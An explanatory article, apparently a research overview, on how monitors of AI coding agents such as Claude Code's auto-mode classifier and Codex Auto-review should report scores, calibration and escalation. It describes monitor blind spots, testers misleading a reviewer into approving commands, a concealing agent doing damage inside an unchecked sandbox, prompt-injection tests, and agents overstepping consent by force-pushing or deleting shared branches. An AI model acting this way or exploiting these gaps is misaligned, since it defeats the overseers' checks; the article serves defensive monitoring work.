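# How monitors of AI agents should report uncertainty: scores, abstention and escalation instead of allow or block

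## Agent monitors and what an allow-or-block verdict leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Its language model produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a shell command and the folder to run it in. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the output, which the model reads before writing its next call. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one session.

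An agent's tool call can be checked before it runs. At first, a person usually did the checking. The agent paused, displayed the command and waited for someone to press "approve". John Hughes reports in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts, and that people stop paying close attention as the prompts pile up. The alternative is a monitor, a separate system that judges an agent's actions before or after they run. A monitor can be a list of fixed rules, a small classifier or, increasingly, a second language model with its own instructions. What it reports about an action is its verdict, which is usually either "allow" or "block".

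Some monitors judge each action before letting it run. Every check adds delay, and a wrong block interrupts legitimate work. Other monitors read the record of what the agent did and flag whatever looks wrong, usually for a person to examine. Their false alerts take up a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent's work, while their correct alerts arrive after the action has already run. OpenAI (2026) describes using both kinds with its coding agent, Codex. A reviewer model decides whether certain requests can run. Separately, when security software raises an alert about something Codex did on a computer, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions in Codex's logs, and passes its analysis to the security team.

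The right arrangement depends largely on whether the action is reversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible. A flag raised an hour after one of these actions is of little use except as a record of the loss. The report recommends layering checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything.

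### Two error rates and a base rate

A binary monitor can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Some developers instead report recall, the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, which is one minus the false-negative rate. To work out how likely a flagged action is to be harmful, one also needs the base rate, the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful.

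Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Its predictive value, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is therefore about 8%, even though it classifies 99% of all actions correctly.

With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false-negative rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

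predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When harm is rare, the predictive value depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. Catching all ten harmful actions at the same 1% false-positive rate would raise the predictive value only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching nine would raise the predictive value to 47%.

An action that this monitor blocks has about a one in twelve chance of being harmful, and an action it allows has about a one in ten thousand chance. The verdict alone gives neither figure. Even with both figures, deciding whether to block requires knowing how much damage the action could do. Stopping eleven harmless actions to prevent one harmful one is worthwhile if the harmful one would wipe a production database, but not if it would only overwrite a scratch file.

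### Four quantities in one verdict

A verdict on an agent's action depends on likelihood, severity and two other factors. A case from Anthropic's internal incident log shows all four. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, keeps separate lines of work called branches. Copies sit on each programmer's machine (local branches) and on a shared server (remote branches). A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic gives this as an example of what its monitor should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

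The likelihood of harm depends on whether any of the matched branches holds work that exists nowhere else or that a colleague still needs. Programmers often keep branches after merging them into the main line, so quite possibly most such deletions hurt nobody. Severity depends on how much the team would lose if one of the branches did hold unmerged work, and on whether anyone could restore it. Authorization, whether the user's instructions cover the action, depends on what the user meant by "old branches". The monitor's evidence is also incomplete. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the output of those calls, so it can see the pattern but can't see the list of branches that the pattern matched.

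The quantities can change independently. If the user had written "delete the remote branches that start with old-", the authorization would be clear, but the possible loss would be just as large. If the agent had created those branches itself an hour earlier, the request would still be vague, but there would be almost nothing to lose. The remedies differ too. Asking the user one question settles what they meant, running a read-only command that lists unmerged branches provides the missing evidence without disturbing anyone, and making a backup reduces the severity. An agent or a person who receives only "block" has to guess which of these would help.

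Harm and authorization overlap, but there are reasons to estimate them separately. Anthropic collected its real examples of dangerous actions largely from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the label "dangerous" partly means "the user did not want this". If harm is simply what the user would object to, one probability might be enough for both. But a monitor has to judge consent from the user's words and damage from the state of the files. Consent also doesn't make every action acceptable. Anthropic's current configuration reference for Claude Code distinguishes "soft deny" rules, which an explicit request can override, from "hard deny" rules, which it cannot. The built-in hard rule concerns data exfiltration, the sending of data to places where it should not go.

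*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors recognize authorization when the operation stays the same. Each of its fifty scenarios places one operation in four contexts. The accompanying evidence shows that the operation is permitted in two contexts and forbidden in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn permission. Three annotators with security experience labeled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186. A monitor that reacts only to how dangerous the operation looks will get half the contexts wrong, because the operation is the same in all four. Qwen3Guard, which classifies content by fixed safety categories, got nearly half of the 160 contexts in the test set wrong. It allowed all 80 permitted operations, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other monitors, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning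 switched on and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 right.

So a capable model can judge authorization when the evidence is written down clearly. That skill carried over unevenly to 1,215 requests from public access-control examples. The same Qwen model was correct on 99.1% of them, while Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests.

The same experiments show that a monitor can block an operation without having judged it. Jing and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model review the 160 cases in two output formats. Both formats blocked all 80 forbidden operations, so they tie on prevented harm, but 71 of the 80 permitted operations ran with one format and only 10 with the other. The second format required findings and supporting evidence, and most of the model's answers did not parse. With that format, 22 of the forbidden operations were blocked because the model judged them forbidden,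 and 58 because it returned no usable answer. In repeated runs, the format left between 117 and 124 of the 160 inputs without a decision. Fixing the format restored the decisions, but the model still allowed up to six forbidden operations in a run.

Deployed products now report a denial differently from a check that produced no usable answer, though the action does not run in either case. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, "Denied by auto mode classifier" means that the monitor classified the call as unsafe, while a dim "Not run" row means that the check produced no usable answer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation of the Codex reviewer, the agent receives timeouts separately from denials, with a note that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

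### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a monitor, a classifier that checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It doesn't check read-only tools or edits to files inside the folder, since version control lets a person review those edits later. At launch the classifier was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6; the default is now Sonnet 5.

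The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second output is final. Most actions clear the first stage, so the reasoning stage runs only on the rest.

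Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back in, the classifier performed worse on its set of overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well and left only tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than in any other variant, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no evidence of their consent.

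Anthropic measured the errors on three sets: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would approve; and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration.

| | False positives, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
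| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, so it can release actions but never add a block. This is why false alerts fall and misses rise. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had stopped, and about 11% of the overeager ones. At the base rate in the earlier example, 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the first stage alone would produce about 850 false alerts a day, with a predictive value near 1%. The full pipeline would produce about 40, with a predictive value near 17%. This makes the monitor much more usable, but misses on overeager actions increase by a factor of two and a half.

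The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine actions out of 52, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic nonetheless calls it "the honest number", since these were real failures by an agent trying to do its job.

The binary verdict also discards information that the system has already computed. The system allows both actions that the first stage never flagged and actions that the first stage flagged but the second released. On these figures, an action in the second group is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as one in the first, assuming that rates from separate test sets carry over to the same traffic.

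In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push (a command that overwrites shared history), a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push that the user had never mentioned. It also treated a user's approval of one earlier action as standing permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A single verdict hides this pattern, whereas a monitor that reported danger and consent separately could have shown that the action was plainly destructive and that the user's permission for it was doubtful, which is a good time to ask the user.

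Anthropic has since moved some way toward treating these quantities separately. The configuration reference now specifies that "clean up the repo" does not count as consent to a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. Claude Code also now gives the classifier more evidence by running a status check before a command that would discard uncommitted work and passing on the result. Missing evidence can now be a reason to block. According to Anthropic's permission modes documentation, the classifier blocks a recursive forced delete whose target is a shell variable if nothing in the conversation it receives gives that variable a value. The agent can clear the block by writing out the actual path.

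Better evidence seems to have helped one monitor catch more attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and the state of the working files, and the miss rate across the attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were built to find weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary traffic. Auto mode also blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, but that figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic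 either.

In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic used two separate scores instead of a single verdict. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one. The comparison needs both scales because severity alone would count a user's deliberate deletion of a database as a failure of oversight.

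### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system restricts where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. To do something outside it, the agent must request approval, and since April 2026 users have been able to let a second Codex agent answer these requests for them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The ratios depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox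 is.

This reviewer receives more than Anthropic's does. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, which OpenAI says it does rarely. In the branch case, it could therefore read the list of matched branches or check which ones hold unmerged work. However, reading tool outputs exposes it to any persuasive or hostile text they contain, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

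The reviewer grades risk and authorization separately and then combines them. Its policy text is public in the open-source Codex repository. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorization from the user and must match no deny rule, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. According to a practitioner's guide, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the output contains a status, a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a user-authorization level (unknown, low, medium or high) and a free-text rationale. If a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete shared branches, the reviewer might grade the action as high risk with low authorization and deny it. If the user had named the branches, the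 risk would be the same but the authorization would be higher, and the deletion could go ahead.

The first version of the reviewer, introduced in March 2026 by the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, used a single risk score and approved an action automatically only if the score was below 80. Early instructions also told the reviewer to rate an action low or medium risk if the user had approved it knowing the concrete risk, so consent lowered the score. Someone who saw a score of 30 in the logs could not have told whether the action was harmless or was dangerous but wanted by the user. The later fields fix this, but they still seem to combine likelihood and severity in one risk level, and the reviewer can describe the quality of the evidence only in the free text.

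OpenAI's published error figures are mostly recall on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, in which instructions planted in a file or web page hijack the agent. The second figure covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the reviewer mostly allowed these additional cases because they were not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. Some of the "misses" are therefore disagreements about severity, which a binary score counts as failures to detect. On the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test set, the reviewer caught 96.1% of action sequences, where denying any one action in a sequence counted as a catch.

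The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Since people approve nearly everything, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct catches, so the true false-positive rate on that sample is probably a little lower. The snapshot's seven denials in 720 are almost exactly the rate at which the reviewer rejected requests that users had approved. The count alone is therefore not evidence that any of the seven was dangerous, and it can't be used to calculate what share of denials were correct.

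OpenAI's 9.7% of missed overeager actions and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable, because the first comes from synthetic cases and the second from 52 real ones, and the two monitors operate at different boundaries. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both companies' systems on prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access. These results measure the agent and its safeguards together, because the monitor isn't tested when the model ignores the planted instruction. OpenAI has also changed Auto-review since the test.

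An agent that deliberately hides its intent is a harder case. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to catch one, because it could write a request that looks benign or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes, but says the classifier can still stop an agent that conceals its reasoning if the resulting action trips a block rule. For cases where the actions look benign and only the reasoning reveals the intent, Anthropic points to a different kind of monitor that reads the reasoning.

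### Outputs other than allow and block

Besides a verdict on the branch deletion, a monitor could give a score, a number for how suspicious the action looks. The score need not be a probability; the Codex cutoff of 80 did not imply that 80% of such actions were harmful. The monitor could also give a severity level, which rates how much damage the deletion would do if it were a mistake, regardless of how likely that is.

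A monitor could also abstain by declining to judge the case. Jing and colleagues counted an explicit "unknown" as an abstention and kept it separate from an answer that failed to parse. This is sound practice because only the explicit "unknown" gives information about the case. Codex's authorization field allows a narrow kind of abstention, in which the reviewer marks the user's consent "unknown" but can still grade the risk.

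Escalation passes the decision to a person or a stronger reviewer. Claude Code's first stage escalates every flagged action to the reasoning stage. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. A user who always wants to decide on particular commands can write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt before the classifier runs.

Finally, a monitor can attach a rationale to any of these. Codex returns one to the agent with each denial. In most Claude Code sessions, the reason is only the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". This identifies the kind of danger, but not whether the action was blocked because of weak consent or missing evidence. In the branch example, a useful rationale would fit in two lines: the command deletes shared branches, the user's message does not mention remote ones, and the monitor's input does not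 show which names the pattern matched.

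## Suspicion scores and calibrated probabilities

People use a monitor's score either to rank sessions or to estimate the chance of harm. A reviewer who has time to read only fifty sessions can pick the most suspicious ones as long as the ranking is right. A rule such as "ask the user whenever the chance of harm is above 5%" works only if the estimate itself is accurate. Many monitors are much better at ranking cases than at estimating probabilities.

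Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies: of the actions scored 20%, about 20% turn out harmful. With *s* for the score and *Y* = 1 for a harmful action, calibration requires

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the monitor uses.

The usual measure of how well a monitor's scores rank actions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

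Scores can rank cases well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09, which changes the probabilities but keeps their order. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores affects the AUROC, so a good AUROC is no evidence of calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite example of a system that assigns every case the base rate, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to tell any two cases apart.

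### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scored actions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of actions that proved harmful, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*h*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Here bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* actions, with average score *s*ₖ and harmful share *h*ₖ. (Papers on safety classifiers often bin by confidence in the chosen label instead, so that a 10% harm score counts as 90% confidence in "safe".) The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score and what happened, with *y*ᵢ equal to 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one:

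Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a monitor scores 100 test actions, 24 of them harmful, and uses only three scores.

| Score | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.06 | 6.6 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.10 | 17.0 |

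The ECE is 0.10, the Brier score 0.170 and the AUROC 0.76. Replacing scores of 0.5 with 0.3 and scores of 0.9 with 0.6 lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.144, while the AUROC stays at 0.76. A useless monitor that scores every action 0.24 also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.182, because the Brier score depends on how well a monitor tells cases apart as well as on whether its scores match the observed frequencies.

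Another weakness of ECE, which Lin and colleagues note, is that the number of bins and the way they are drawn can change which method scores best. For agent monitors, the weighting by bin size is a bigger problem. Suppose a monitor gives accurate scores near zero to 9,900 of 10,000 actions and a score of 0.8 to the other 100. If only 8 of those 100 are harmful, the one score that would trigger a response is ten times too high, yet the ECE is only about 0.007. Anyone evaluating a monitor for rare harm should therefore check the high scores separately. Log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, also helps because one confident mistake can raise it sharply.

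### Getting a score from a language model

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. If a monitor must answer "safe" or "unsafe", its developer can read off the two probabilities and rescale them to sum to one:

*s* = *p*(unsafe) / [*p*(safe) + *p*(unsafe)]

Claude Code's yes-or-no first stage computes a token probability for every answer, but developers who rent a model often can't see these probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens instead of twenty.

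The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. Hsiao tested 18 models as judges of text, for example on whether a summary is faithful to its source, and found that the old objection, that models state too much confidence and favor a few round numbers, has weakened. With OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, stated percentages became less sensitive than token-based scores to how subjective the task was, reversing the earlier result. Warning the judge that it had been overconfident in the past cut calibration error by an average of 3.6 percentage points in newer flagship models and 4.5 in older ones. Making the judge argue both sides first had almost no effect on calibration by itself. The warning might work less well for an agent monitor. If nearly all actions are harmless and the monitor is rightly sure of this, making it less confident could raise thousands of suspicion scores that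 were correct.

Framing also matters when agents predict whether they will succeed at a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate, and that asking agents to look for bugs instead gave the best calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so developers can't assume that the next model will fix the problem.

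A monitor can also rate an action on a five-point scale. Models tend to give the same few ratings most of the time, so the G-Eval method averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability. If a model puts 60% on "2", 30% on "3" and 10% on "4", the score is 2.5. This gives a finer ranking, but a score of 2.5 can't be read as a probability of harm until someone measures how often actions with that score prove harmful.

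Finally, a developer can run the same monitor twenty times and use the share of runs that return "block" as the score. This mostly measures how consistent the monitor is, so a monitor that mistakes a harmless command for a dangerous one on every run will give it a score of 100%.

These methods can give the same action different scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a calibration result for one kind of score doesn't apply to another. Developers who have a model's weights can also train a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does.

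The agent's own token probabilities seem to be a poor substitute for a separate monitor, although they require no extra computation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a model's solutions to mathematics problems. With false alarms allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, a separate verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

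### How good the scores are

The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo took real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures such as exposed passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions. Sixteen models then rated 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10 using a written rubric. The scale measures severity, not the chance of harm. "Calibration" here means agreement with a reference rating from a more elaborate pipeline of models that were told what the failure was.

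Apollo measured ranking with Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings match. The best single ranker, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 0.90. Apollo also measured how far scores were from the reference on average. For GPT-5.5, this distance was 0.90 points on the ten-point scale.

Two of Apollo's examples show what these averages can hide. In one session, with a reference severity of 8, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. In the other, with a reference severity of 2, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. GPT-5.5 gave both sessions a 7. Opus 4.8 gave them 5 and 3, which is the right order. A team that sent everything rated 7 or higher to a person would review both sessions with GPT-5.5 and neither with Opus 4.8. Apollo picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, so they aren't typical,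 but they reflect systematic tendencies. Claude models often identify a violation correctly and then discount it, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discount the least. Developers therefore can't simply keep the same threshold when they switch models.

Averaging the scores of several models helps a little. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together reached a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85, and the best trio lowered the error to 0.82. Apollo chose these combinations on the same data it used to score them, so the true gains are probably smaller. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped less, because it cancels random variation but not the model's bias. Models from one company also tend to err on the same sessions. The correlation between errors was 0.78 for the closest pair of Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so adding a second model helps more if it comes from another company.

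For most judges, ignored instructions were the hardest failures to rate, and unwanted deletions were among the easiest. This fits Anthropic's finding that its classifier usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

The main reason to doubt these results is that models produced the reference ratings. Apollo Research's staff agreed with the pipeline in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but a judge could still score well by sharing the pipeline's biases. In a second test with 1,094 sessions, Apollo found that removing the rubric from the prompt made calibration worse, but cautioned that this was partly expected because the pipeline had used the same rubric to produce the reference ratings.

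Guard models, the classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and responses, output probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen of them, including its own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five of the thirteen, and its ranking measure, AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), is similar to AUROC but focuses on the quality of the flagged cases.

| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC, higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
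|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks cases best but has the worst ECE of the five. It also made many of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable ECE, but its log loss is more than three times that of any other model in the table, which suggests that it made some extremely confident errors. ECE also varies widely between the datasets behind these averages. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 3.2% on one set of chatbot responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation data. LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated overall, had ECEs of 1.9% and 16.0% on the same two sets. A low ECE in a model's documentation is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be on a new kind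 of input.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that all of them had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Under jailbreak attacks, which disguise harmful requests to get past safeguards, WildGuard classified prompts very well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A small experiment suggests that one cause is bias unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful. The original Llama Guard put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% when the prompt was a single blank space and at 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe", though neither prompt asks for anything harmful.

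Guard models judge conversations and Apollo's judges rated severity, so the evidence on them doesn't directly test whether monitors are well calibrated when they estimate the probability that an agent's action is harmful. But monitors are unlikely to be well calibrated on that harder task unless someone has worked on it.

### Recalibration

If a monitor is wrong in a consistent way, its developer can correct the scores without retraining it, by using labeled cases to fit a curve from old scores to new ones. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the logit of the score, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)]. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, a score of 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the observed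 frequencies, which is more flexible but needs more data.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, such corrections helped modestly and sometimes made calibration worse. They chose *T* on one dataset and applied it to the others. The average ECE for judging responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best-calibrated model on that task. Another method, contextual calibration, measures a model's bias on an empty input and divides it out. It needs no labels, and it lowered the average ECE for prompt classification for five of the six models but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for the sixth, WildGuard.

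Afrin and Shihab tested this transfer problem with eight small models, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summarization and code. The researchers fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for 448 combinations. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of the combinations, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on just sixteen labeled cases from the new area instead reduced that 13% to 9%.

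That is encouraging, but sixteen cases were enough because correct and incorrect answers were both common. If one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of sixteen has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one. Developers therefore test monitors on sets with a much higher share of harmful actions than real traffic, which creates a different error.

### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, and it scores an action 80%. On that set, the odds that the action is harmful are 4 to 1. Since harmful and harmless actions are equally common there, a score of 80% must be four times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio. In a deployment where 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood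 ratio gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4%.

With *b*₀ for the base rate in the test set and *b* for the one in deployment, the general correction is

odds of harm = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*b*₀/(1 − *b*₀)].

| Score calibrated on a half-harmful test set | Probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.975% | 80% |

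All the scores that matter in deployment fall within the last percentage point of the test scale. Temperature scaling can't correct for this, because it leaves a score of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each explain a text, which gives a likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues state that their method of turning this ratio into a probability assumes the two classes are equally common.

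Human reviewers have the same problem. The auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) were told that half of the projects they would see contained sabotage. The paper calculates that if only 1% did, about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be right.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless actions differ between the test and deployment, and that each kind of action looks the same in both. When Afrin and Shihab simulated a change in the base rate alone, correcting with the true rate lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173, and correcting with a rate estimated from unlabeled scores lowered it to 0.214. Between real subject areas, correcting with the estimated rate made results worse 49% of the time, because the cases themselves had also changed. For an agent monitor,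 the most likely mismatch is that synthetic attacks are more blatant than real mistakes. The test would then overstate the likelihood ratio of a high score, and even the corrected probability would be too high.

The result also depends on the base rate of harmful actions, which nobody knows exactly. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful rather than 1 in 1,000, the 9% in the table becomes 1%. The rate surely differs between reading a file and deleting a database, so a separate estimate for each kind of action would be better than one for all traffic, but separate estimates would need even more labels.

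### Why the top of the scale stays uncertain

High scores matter most and are the hardest to check. If reviewers examine a random sample of 52 actions that a monitor scored 99% and find that every one was harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. The reviewers therefore can't tell whether the monitor is wrong once in twenty flags or once in a thousand.

Anthropic's test sets contained 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If a monitor's top band of scores captured 10 of the 52 and 2 of the 10,000, and all the ordinary calls were harmless, the likelihood ratio would be about 960. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm would then be 49%. But both counts are small, and taking each to the far end of its 95% interval puts the probability anywhere from about 13% to 93%. Ordinary traffic is plentiful, so the developer could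 score more of it to estimate more precisely how often harmless calls fall in the top band. The uncertainty from having only ten harmful cases in the band would still leave a range of about 35% to 61%.

Splitting the top band more finely, to distinguish 90% from 99%, would leave only a few harmful cases in each part. Splitting by type of harm would have the same problem, although a monitor may well be calibrated for deletions but not for leaked credentials. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a team would have to review about 52,000 randomly chosen actions to find another 52 harmful ones. Real examples also come mostly from actions that somebody noticed, so a team can learn little from them about harmful actions that nobody noticed. Synthetic examples are easier to get, but Apollo Research found the extreme ones hard to insert plausibly, and only 45 of its 2,904 sessions had the top severity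 of 10.

Harmless examples can also be scarce. Shenoy and colleagues had only 49 audits of honest projects, so a threshold that none of them crossed could still have a false-positive rate of almost 6%.

A developer in this position can report a range for the top band, or a floor such as "at least 10%", but the data can't support a figure as precise as "97%". Reviewers can still use the order of the scores to decide what to review first.

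### Adding up evidence over a session

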